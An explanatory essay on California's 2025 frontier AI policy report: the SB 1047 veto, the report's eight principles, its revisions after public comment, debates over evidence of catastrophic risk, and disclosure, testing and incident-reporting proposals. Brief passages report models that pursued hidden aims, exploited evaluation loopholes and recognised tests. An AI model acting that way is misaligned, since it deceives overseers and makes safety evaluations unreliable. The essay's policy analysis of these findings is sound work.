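# The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (June 2025) and how it was revised

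## How the report was written and what it recommends

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues (2025), is a study of how California might regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it on September 29, 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The authors, writing as the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the Working Group), released a draft for public comment on March 18, 2025 and the final report on June 17. On September 29, 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that "builds on recommendations" in the report, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

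Both the report and the law deal with foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that take a lot of data and computing to build and that developers can use for many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues named Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples, and all three are now well behind the frontier. The legislative fight began over the possibility that such models could contribute to a catastrophe. For instance, a model might help a novice make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Another fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act harmfully and no human can direct or stop them.

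### The veto and the request

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, as Fortune (2024) reported, and would have placed safety duties on their developers. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized it, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training a model and build in a way to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model's risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, with outside auditors checking the work. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models.

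In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous or more so. Its standards also did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for basic tasks. Newsom also criticized the bill as "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he seems to have meant a study of where the technology is heading.

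Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He was responding to one of the arguments against the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI had maintained that the federal government, not the states, should handle national security risks such as the spread of CBRN weapons.

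On the same day, Newsom asked three academic leaders for help with "workable guardrails", according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at UC Berkeley. They were assigned an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks, in language taken from the veto.

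Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would hold original developers liable for misuse they could not foresee. She also argued that its "kill switch" would scare programmers away from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify and which academic research depends on. She called the bill's threshold of cost or computing power arbitrary and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. But she wrote "I am not anti-AI governance" and offered to work with Wiener on a better law.

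The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed her reading of the bill. He replied that it did not require developers to predict every use, only to take "reasonable safeguards" against a short list of critical harms such as mass casualties and large-scale cyberattacks. The kill-switch objection also looks weaker against the bill that reached Newsom's desk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to turn off only the models they "directly control", which presumably excludes copies on other people's computers.

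### The draft, the comments and the final text

In December 2024 the three co-leads announced that they would release a draft in the first quarter of 2025, gather feedback, and publish a final report by summer, and they kept to that schedule (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). The final report lists 23 authors, with Bommasani and Singer as lead writers. All 23 were at Stanford, UC Berkeley or the Carnegie Endowment and wrote in a personal capacity.

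Twenty-four experts reviewed the draft, eleven of them from Stanford or Berkeley. Their views on AI differed. One was Yoshua Bengio, who has warned for years of catastrophic risk and who led the International AI Safety Report, the Working Group's main source on AI's capabilities and potential harms. Another was the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent skeptic of such warnings.

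CalMatters, a California news site, described the draft from Li's group as pushing lawmakers to bring more transparency into how developers make and operate their models, and reported that it was earning praise. The draft did not argue against regulation. Newsom's office called it a working paper and passed on the group's invitation to comment (Office of the Governor of California, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader*, 2025).

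The public had three weeks, until April 8, to comment on the draft. The comment form had five broad, optional questions, such as what respondents found valuable in the draft and on which topics they saw scientists struggling to reach consensus. None was a yes-or-no question about a specific rule. Bommasani and colleagues received over 60 submissions. The vast majority came from academia, industry and civil society, each of which supplied at least a quarter of the total.

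The Working Group promised on the form not to publish or attribute individual responses, so the final report summarizes the comments without naming who made them. It uses "some", "several" or "many" instead of counts and, for brevity, omits the praise. A few organizations published their own submissions. These include *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, by Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025); the submission from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, cited below as CDT (2025); and the AI Alliance coalition's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*.

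A reader can use these documents to match requests to revisions. Some matches suggest that a request led to a revision, but none proves it. Another commenter may have asked for the same thing, and the authors attribute their revisions to further review and "the rapid pace of change" in the field as well as to feedback. They also say that they disagree with many of the criticisms they summarize.

The final report keeps the draft's main subjects, but the authors list changes to every main section, including new paragraphs on evidence for frontier AI risks.

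### The eight principles

Bommasani and colleagues condense their advice into eight principles, which they intend as a package and describe with the phrase "trust but verify".

Principles 1 to 3 concern how lawmakers make decisions. Lawmakers should weigh the benefits of AI against its material risks and prefer targeted rules (principle 1). They should also base policy on evidence (principle 2), which the Working Group takes to include prediction, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm. The report notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. This broad definition matters because if only observed harm counted, a legislature could never act on a catastrophe that had not happened yet. Principle 3 is to think about safety early, since early choices tend to last. The report's example is the internet, whose designers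 wrote its early protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another, leaving security gaps that later engineers found very hard to close.

The report also recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what earlier technology already posed. If a search engine turns up the recipe for a poison, a chatbot that repeats the recipe adds little risk, but one that works out why a novice's first attempt failed may add a lot.

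Principles 4 to 7 ask the state to obtain information that developers now mostly keep to themselves:

- Developers should publish information about their systems, following standards that policymakers set, and independent parties should verify their safety claims (principle 4).
- More transparency would help accountability, competition and public trust, because the industry has no settled norms of disclosure (principle 5).
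- The state should protect whistleblowers and encourage third-party evaluation, the testing of a model by people independent of its developer. One means is a researcher safe harbor: legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith (principle 6).
- Government should set up adverse event reporting, a system that collects reports of harm or malfunction after a product is in use. US agencies already run such systems for vaccines and aviation (principle 7).

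The Working Group calls measures like these evidence-generating policy, meaning rules meant to produce information that later rules can be based on. They are the California Report's main answer to the complaint that nobody knows enough to regulate. They also have political appeal, since legislators who fear catastrophic risk and legislators who doubt it can both vote to gather more information.

Principle 8 concerns which developers and models a law should cover. Such a law normally needs a threshold, a measured value above which a rule applies to a developer or model. The most common measure so far has been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, but a threshold could also be based on the number of users or on test results. The report recommends that lawmakers choose a measure that fits the rule's aim and make sure officials can later change both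 the measure and the threshold value.

SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a dangerous model, required a shutdown mechanism and created a board of overseers. None of the report's eight principles recommends any of these measures, but the report does not argue against them either. It neither endorses nor opposes any bill, and offers the principles as material that state officials "could consider" when drafting laws. By July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was describing Wiener's new bill, SB 53, as one that "seeks to implement" the Working Group's recommendations.

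The report also leaves out AI's effects on labor, the environmental impact of data centers and most specific kinds of misuse, because its authors understood Newsom's request to be about governing frontier models. Some commenters wanted rules for particular uses of AI, others wanted public money for research computing, and a few doubted that California could exercise meaningful oversight at all. The authors treated these topics as out of scope too.

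The omission of particular uses is a little awkward, since Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. The Working Group discusses thresholds based on a model's impact, including its use in hiring or housing, but does not say how the state should regulate those uses.

### State law and Congress

While the Working Group was revising the report, Congress was considering President Donald Trump's spending bill, which contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Such preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could have left California with little power to act on the Working Group's advice. Newsom's office put the conflict in the headline of its June 17 announcement, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

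Bommasani and colleagues report that they rewrote the introduction to treat the relation between state and federal policy more rigorously. In the final text, they refer to the states' "fundamental obligation to their citizens to keep them safe" and say that state policy can leave a path open for federal action that gives consumers "a comparable degree of protection". They accept that Congress may take over the field if it replaces what it removes with something similar, which a bare moratorium would not have done. The introduction does not name the moratorium, but Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* quoted this passage in its account of the pending ban.

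The usual argument for preemption is that complying with fifty different state laws would be expensive. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy acknowledges this problem and proposes harmonization, in which states align their standards with one another and with those of other jurisdictions. It mentions bills in Illinois and New York that would require frontier developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual audits.

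The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also responds to the worry that regulation will make the United States lose its lead. It argues that American technology has sold abroad partly because of its quality and safety, and that a serious failure could discredit American AI just as other countries are adopting it. This is plausible, but the support is thin. The report cites the past success of semiconductors, cloud computing and consumer internet services, but no measured effect of safety rules on sales.

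The revision also brought state and federal conflict into the historical case studies. In the final report's account of tobacco, weaker federal regulation preempted more assertive state efforts. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line of warning on cigarette packs, whereas a proposed South Dakota law would have required a skull and crossbones. When the report came out in June 2025, Congress was considering a proposal to preempt state AI laws.

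It is hard to say how much of this revision came from commenters, because their comments and the events in Washington both gave reasons for it. Some commenters had raised fragmentation, harmonization and competitiveness in the spring, and the authors note that several comments on California's importance to American AI arrived before the "recent developments at the federal level".

The Senate voted the moratorium down 99 to 1 in the summer of 2025 (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). Preemption returned in 2026, first in a House draft that would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*; Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate proposal followed and was still a draft in mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would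 let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it too would override state AI laws.

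## What counts as evidence of catastrophic risk

Any government that writes rules for frontier AI will have to decide how much evidence of a coming catastrophe it needs before it acts. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, none of the disasters that worried the bill's supporters had happened, so the evidence consisted of laboratory tests, forecasts and comparisons with other technologies.

### The argument from uncertainty

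In medicine, evidence-based policy often relies on randomized trials. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy cannot meet that standard yet, because researchers have no rigorous science of evaluating models. They therefore count prediction, simulation and historical comparison as evidence. Their nuclear example only partly supports this choice, because physicists can calculate the effects of a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, while nobody has a comparable theory of what a terrorist could do with a language model. Predictions can count as evidence, but a legislature still has to judge how good each one is.

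The Working Group describes an "evidence dilemma", a term from the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Legislators who act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave society unprepared.

Some risks do not pose this dilemma. Bommasani and colleagues, following the same source, list scams, sexual abuse imagery, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations as harms with clear evidence. They list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale disruption of the labor market separately, as risks for which the evidence is unclear but growing. Some experts who interpret that evidence think such harms are decades away, while others think harm to whole societies could come within months.

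For this uncertain group, the Working Group advises focusing on marginal risk. Researchers can measure it with an uplift study, which compares people who have access to a model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that such studies are rare for weapons because running one, or publishing the results, could violate national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often substitute harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Marginal risk, which the Working Group wants policymakers to center their decisions on, is therefore very hard to measure.

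Marginal risk also does not fit loss of control well. Earlier tools such as search engines do not pursue goals of their own, so there is hardly any baseline risk to subtract.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy concludes that the state should respond to "inconclusive" evidence with policies that generate more of it: disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting. Such rules leave legislators better informed if the fears prove right, and impose a relatively small burden if they don't. This seems a sensible response to the dilemma, but the new evidence could still arrive too late if capabilities leapt suddenly. None of the report's eight principles gives a level of evidence at which a state should go further and restrict a model.

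The draft's general approach was popular. CDT praised its position that evidence-based policy should not be purely reactive, and warned that evidence would develop too slowly without government action. In its response to the draft, Anthropic called transparency a potentially "low-cost, high-impact" way to learn about a new technology.

### The internet, tobacco and oil

Bommasani and colleagues use three historical cases to show how waiting can cause harm. For the internet, they cite a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes, and argue that policymakers responded to single incidents instead of fixing the underlying weaknesses. In 1988, a Cornell graduate student released the Morris worm, a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and could not stop it. It compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this case that governments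 should assess risks early, while a design is still easy to change.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy uses the tobacco industry to argue for transparency. A 1954 study found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but the companies stressed uncertainty in public. A 1998 legal settlement committed them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The report concludes that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, and that somebody independent should check those disclosures.

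The energy case also supports using simulations as evidence. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. The researchers' models gave good evidence of harm long before most of it occurred, and independent assessors could have shown that evidence to policymakers.

The internet case has drawn the sharpest criticism. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) calls it "really bad history". It objects that there was no Internet Protocol to secure in the mid-1970s and that the crimes in the 1976 article cannot have taken place on the internet. It also objects to the draft's claim that researchers had identified the worm's underlying weaknesses "decades earlier", which would put the discovery in about 1968. These objections to the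 chronology look right as far as the internet itself is concerned, but the final report still includes the "decades earlier" claim. The report's cost estimates are also inconsistent. It says that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but the next sentence puts consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

The reviewer accepts that early choices constrain later ones but draws the opposite lesson, arguing that because people make those choices in ignorance, regulators should respond to problems as they arise and look at most three or four years ahead. The main question is how much regulators can know early on. If they can know very little, that is a strong objection to rules that fix a technology's design, but a much weaker one to rules that make developers report what they have found.

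Other commenters objected to the tobacco and energy cases, arguing that AI companies already publish safety reports, testing results and plans for managing risk, and so are more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies were. Bommasani and colleagues reply that they do not mean to suggest AI companies share those industries' motives, and that it remains to be seen whether the companies will keep their public commitments. *California's AI Working Group Report is good*, a response from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, endorsed the analogy because AI developers resist disclosure rules.

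The commenters have a point, because tobacco and oil companies hid strong evidence of harm, whereas much of the public evidence of danger from AI in 2025 came from the developers. But the developers mostly chose what to publish, so the analogy still gives some support to the case for disclosure, though it is much weaker as evidence of how dangerous AI is.

The California Report chose all three cases because regulation could have changed the outcome, and in each case the danger was real. This selection is a problem because a legislator can learn from the cases how much harm waiting can do, but not how often early warnings turn out to be false alarms, which is the other half of the evidence dilemma. Some commenters complained that the cases left out policy failures. The report also briefly describes pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, but these are success stories too. Seat belts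 have saved over 8,900 lives a year, according to the federal road safety agency.

### What the authors added after March

The draft called the evidence on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons inconclusive, as SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025) noted. In the final text, Bommasani and colleagues write that the evidence linking foundation models to loss of control and to CBRN weapons risks from novices "has grown", even since the March draft.

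The report relies largely on what developers disclosed. In late February 2025, OpenAI rated its risk level as medium for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy. In April, it wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. That meant Google thought a revised model might, within a few months, help attackers cut the cost of a major attack by a factor of ten or more.

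Anthropic wrote in February of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, which it required for any model able to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use CBRN weapons. In May it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. (The California Report has a stray "not" here, so that Anthropic seems unable to rule out that the safeguards were unnecessary.)

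The February disclosures came out before the draft, so they cannot show that the evidence grew after it. The April and May disclosures can show this, but they are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that it exists.

The new passage states that OpenAI's o3 "outperforms 94% of expert virologists". Bengio and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, as o3 beating 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols (the written procedures for experiments). This skill is worrying in a model because people usually acquire it through hands-on lab work, and the lack of it holds novices back. The result is evidence of a capability, but only indirect evidence of marginal risk. It does not show whether a novice with o3 could obtain the materials, carry out the procedures and produce a weapon, and it does not compare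 that novice with one who has only a search engine.

More direct evidence was available. Bengio and colleagues describe a study, which they attribute to Anthropic, in which models without safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone on tasks standing in for acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier uplift studies had found small effects or none, but they used small samples and models that soon became outdated. Bommasani and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4 on other points, such as the model's ability to help users find nuclear-grade uranium. Their new passage does not mention an uplift study, which is surprising given their advice on marginal risk.

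The new passage on loss of control describes models that appeared to share their developers' aims while pursuing others, exploited loopholes in their tasks and could often tell a test from real use. The report calls these effects "currently benign". Singer said similarly in an interview that the findings did not indicate an immediate risk but that people must take such risks seriously, according to Pasadena Now's *Newsom's New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025). A model that can recognize a test may behave better in it than in real use, which would make the rest of the evidence less reliable too.

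The final report still uses the word "inconclusive" in a summary of risks, shortly before stating that the evidence has grown. Both can be true, because evidence can become stronger without settling a question. The summary also covers risks that the new passage does not discuss, such as labor market disruption. Still, the authors seem to have added the new material without reworking the old, and they never say how much closer to conclusive the evidence is now.

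The final report revised the draft's description of people who warn of extreme risks. The draft, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, considered what would follow if "those who speculate about the most extreme risks" were right. The final version refers to "those whose analysis points to the most extreme risks". The new wording is more respectful of their warnings, but in both versions the authors are uncertain whether these people are right, and say that the costs of inaction would be extremely high if they were.

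### Whether demands for evidence delay regulation

The Working Group's approach grew out of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which argued that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy" in response. Li, Bommasani and fifteen other researchers wrote that proposal, and five of the seventeen later helped write the California Report.

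Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, criticized this proposal the month before the California draft came out. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that a high standard of proof will lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose which failures to disclose, and some harms are much easier to measure than others. An unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for instance, flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights made its engineers less attentive to warnings.

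Industries can also exploit the demand for evidence. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that companies used in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unlabeled quotations and invite readers to guess the sources. One is from a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it doesn't prove the letter wrong, because the evidence for a risk is sometimes thin.

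They are also suspicious of the 2024 proposal itself, whose milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk, they call "unworkably vague". They argue that anyone who wanted to delay a law could say researchers had not reached the milestones yet. They add that five of the proposal's authors, including Li and the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Li and Liang also co-wrote the California Report, which lists only Stanford as their affiliation.

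The most useful part of the critique is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that process rules that make developers document and report what they are doing are more useful the less anyone knows.

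SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was substantive, whereas its requirements for written safety protocols and outside audits were mostly about process. If this distinction is sound, a lack of evidence could have justified removing the ban, but not vetoing the rest of the bill.

The Working Group and its critics largely agree on process rules. When Bommasani and colleagues recommend evidence-generating policy, they cite *Pitfalls* and *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), a sequel to the 2024 proposal. The sequel's authors include Singer and all three co-leads of the Working Group. How much evidence would justify a substantive rule remains open.

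Others thought the draft already gave speculative risks too much weight. The Internet Governance Project welcomed the advice on marginal risk, but argued that the harms the draft listed, such as malware and deception, were familiar internet problems. It wanted rules for particular applications instead of models. Such rules would work for flight control software, which has a definite use and an existing regulator, but it is harder to see how they would work for a novice who asks a general-purpose chatbot about pathogens.

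Jonathan Mehta Stein, chair of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, had nearly the opposite complaint. He told CalMatters that the draft mainly urged California to "wait and see" and that this could take momentum away from bills on already documented harms.

Supporters of SB 1047 were fairly positive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed the bill and has campaigned for whistleblower protections at AI companies, told CalMatters that the draft "seems like progress to me", though he wanted more specific proposals. Dean Ball, a researcher who had welcomed the veto of SB 1047, called the draft a "promising step", according to SiliconANGLE. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the coalition's adviser Steve Wimmer considered the final report a positive step forward.

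### The evidence since June 2025

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers research published before December 2025. Bommasani and Singer both belonged to the report's writing group, so it is not a fully independent check on the Working Group. The report finds that AI systems may provide substantially more help with biological weapons than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this. Experts still disagree about how much the difficulty of getting equipment and materials and carrying out complex procedures would hinder a novice.

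The evidence on cyberattacks has changed more. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues still listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with unclear evidence. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations, but they were still unsure whether it would help attackers or defenders more.

AI agents also became able to handle longer tasks. In June 2025, the California Report stated that models could not independently carry out long projects, such as programming or research tasks lasting several days. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that coding agents could reliably do some jobs that take a human programmer about 30 minutes, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That is still well short of a project lasting days. Models also still cannot reliably avoid making false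 statements, another limit listed in the California Report.

How close the evidence comes to showing loss of control depends on how the term is defined. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where nobody has a clear path to regaining control, and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. Bommasani and colleagues use it more broadly, for models that act harmfully without direct human control. The 2026 findings come closer to the broader definition because models were finding loopholes in evaluations more often. These loopholes may harm nobody, but they could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed until after a model's release.

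## Disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting

A developer's own tests can miss a dangerous capability, and outsiders usually learn only what the developer chooses to tell them about those tests. The Working Group's "trust but verify" measures, principles 4 to 7 of its report, are meant to address both problems.

### What developers would publish

Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose more about where their training data came from, how they assess and reduce risks, how they protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, how they and others tested a model before release, and how people use it afterwards. They generally prefer publication to confidential reports, because journalists, academics and civil society groups often notice first when a technology is doing harm. Developers of open models cannot easily see what people do with downloaded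 copies, so the report suggests the sites hosting those models publish figures on downloads or users.

The main evidence of secrecy is the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose first author is also Bommasani. The index scored 14 major developers on what they had made public. They averaged 47 percent for information about risks, 32 percent for the sources of training data, 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for a model's impact after release. But developers were becoming more open. According to figures CDT cited in its submission, they met an average of 37 of the index's 100 indicators in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024.

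Most of this disclosure was voluntary, so the rise could be an argument against new rules. CDT thought voluntary disclosure was unstable and pointed out that some companies had started to cut back under competitive pressure. It cited an April 2025 news report that Google was releasing Gemini models faster than their safety reports.

CDT also wanted the Working Group to tie each disclosure to a specific purpose. A company that rates a model's risk as "medium" has told outside experts very little, because they cannot check how it reached the rating. CDT asked for enough detail for independent experts to replicate a developer's tests. It noted that the research group Epoch AI had tested OpenAI's o3-mini on a mathematics benchmark and got substantially different results from OpenAI's.

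Some of this seems to have reached the final text. The final report adds that transparency works best when it is "purposeful, actionable, and outcome-focused", and it adds safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. CDT had asked to know how a developer decided that it had reduced a risk enough, and a safety case could show outsiders this. But the final report sets no standard of detail for test results. It also leaves out CDT's idea that developers might update their disclosures at regular intervals, to cover the many small changes they make to a model between major releases.

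CDT also warned that a disclosure rule can violate the First Amendment if it forces a company to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court cast doubt on another California transparency law in a case brought by X Corp. The final report acknowledges the problem and notes that courts are more likely to uphold a rule that requires "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and is not unduly burdensome.

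Industry groups had other objections. The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, told the Working Group that its emphasis on training data "may be excessive", since knowing what went into a model does not guarantee that it performs well in a given job. It also wanted trade secrets protected. The AI Alliance asked the Working Group to explain why California needed new AI rules when existing laws could cover many cases, and called it "counterproductive to unduly add to this confusion and complexity".

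Bommasani and colleagues answer that AI companies disclose so little that they could publish more with minimal harm to security, privacy or competition. Companies already produce much of the information for internal use, and states can limit duplication by aligning their rules. Developers can publish anything their competitors already know and share more sensitive material only with the government.

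This is persuasive for safety policies and test results, which several companies were already publishing. It is less persuasive for training data, because a developer and the state may disagree about what competitors know. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

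### Outside testers and whistleblowers

Developers can disclose only what they know, so the Working Group also wants independent researchers to test models. Thousands of people are willing to do this, far more than any company employs or contracts for the work, and they may notice problems that affect people unlike the company's staff.

However, developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and these researchers may lose access to the model or face legal action if they expose a flaw. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor like the one for outside cybersecurity testers. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea and add that researchers need a way to pass on what they find. A jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, often works on other companies' models too, so those companies also need to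 be told.

"Safe harbor" can also mean a rule that shields AI companies from lawsuits if they take certain precautions. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), called such a shield a risky strategy while nobody knows how large the dangers are or which precautions work. The final report clarifies that it means protection for researchers, not companies, but it doesn't include the warning against shielding companies that Weil and Arnold had wanted.

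CDT noted that the draft omitted third-party testing before a model's release, and asked the Working Group to consider how to encourage developers to give qualified outsiders early access. The final report calls for public disclosure of how much time and access outside testers had, and whether the developer paid them. The closest it comes to an incentive is a suggestion that developers who do enough testing before release, and publish a summary, could be exempt from mandatory incident reporting. This exemption is odd because incident reporting is meant to catch what testing missed.

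Employees may know about dangers that neither published documents nor outside tests reveal. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but a developer can take serious risks with a new model without breaking one. The draft suggested broader protection that would cover, for example, reports of conduct that violates a company's own policies.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a companion submission to Weil and Arnold's, objected that tying whistleblower protection to breaches of company policy would give companies a reason not to adopt strict policies. They proposed following federal law, which protects federal employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They also asked that the report mention California's Labor Code, which already protects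 employees who report lawbreaking, and recommend a secure government hotline or office.

The final report makes none of these changes. It still uses the example of a company that violates its own policy, and it does not discuss the Labor Code provision or a hotline. The authors also added whistleblower protection for people who are not employees, such as contractors. They think this could improve accountability but would cost developers more. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, an advocacy group, welcomed the attention to whistleblowers but wrote that the protections under discussion "fall short of international best practices".

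### Reporting incidents

Some failures appear only when many people are using a model. Bommasani and colleagues propose an adverse event reporting system in which developers would have to file reports and users could do so voluntarily. Regulators would need to define the kind of harm to be reported but not its cause, so the reports could reveal dangers nobody had predicted. The reports would go to agencies with expertise in the relevant field, which could often act under existing law.

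Similar systems in other fields show how incident reporting can go wrong. If the criteria are too broad, important reports get lost among trivial ones. People may also fail to report incidents even when the law requires it, as has happened with adverse reactions to vaccines. NASA's aviation reporting system keeps reports confidential and gives some immunity to people who file them, to encourage reporting. These systems can also be expensive. One estimate puts the federal government's cost for mandatory cyber incident reporting in the billions of dollars over ten years.

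Several commenters complained that the draft did not define terms such as "adverse event" and "harm". In response, the final report puts more emphasis on starting with a small set of tightly defined harms and widening it later. It still leaves the hardest decision, how to define those harms, to legislators.

The Transparency Coalition, in *California's AI Working Group Report is good*, asked why mandatory reporting should cover only adverse events, and suggested random sampling of AI systems in use. The final report does not take up this suggestion, which would have helped with underreporting because random sampling does not depend on a company admitting that something went wrong.

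The final California Report on Frontier AI Policy adds passages on internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company. It notes that biosecurity rules apply to research whether or not anyone releases the results. An incident reporting system that covered only products on the market would miss accidents with unreleased models.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

Companies can disclose a danger without reducing it. Weil and Arnold point out that the basic science of climate change has been clear for decades, but this was far from enough to make fossil fuel companies act in society's interest. They think a carbon price would have done more, because it would have made companies pay for the damage. Liability could do the same for AI by making developers pay when their systems cause harm. Developers would owe more for greater harm but could choose their own precautions,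 and courts would decide cases after the facts are known. The Transparency Coalition also asked for product liability.

Liability offers limited protection against catastrophe because no company could pay for a large enough one. Still, Weil and Arnold have a good case that disclosure alone is not enough. The final report says little about liability, except that disclosure and outside verification might reduce a company's exposure to it. It keeps a line from the draft about encouraging insurance but does not add the liability rules that, as Weil and Arnold had explained, give companies a reason to buy it.

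Anthropic argued for starting with disclosure. In March 2025 no rule required frontier developers to have a safety policy, publish it or document their tests, and some did not. Anthropic thought the government could require these steps in a "light-touch way" that would not impede innovation. Anthropic already took them, so such a rule would have required little change from it while binding its competitors, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

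Some scholars call disclosure that replaces real change "transparency washing". CDT feared that token disclosures would use up the limited political will for regulating AI. Bommasani and colleagues reply that officials, reporters and researchers can all use the information companies publish to hold them to account. They also recommend a concrete plan for analyzing the information and basing decisions on it. The report does not supply such a plan, though it is the important part. On whistleblowers, the report says it deliberately avoids the subject of enforcement.

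Weil and Arnold value disclosure as preparation for further action, and the Working Group calls it necessary for accountability but often insufficient. The two sides differ mainly on whether lawmakers should set up the consequences at the same time as disclosure.

### What California enacted

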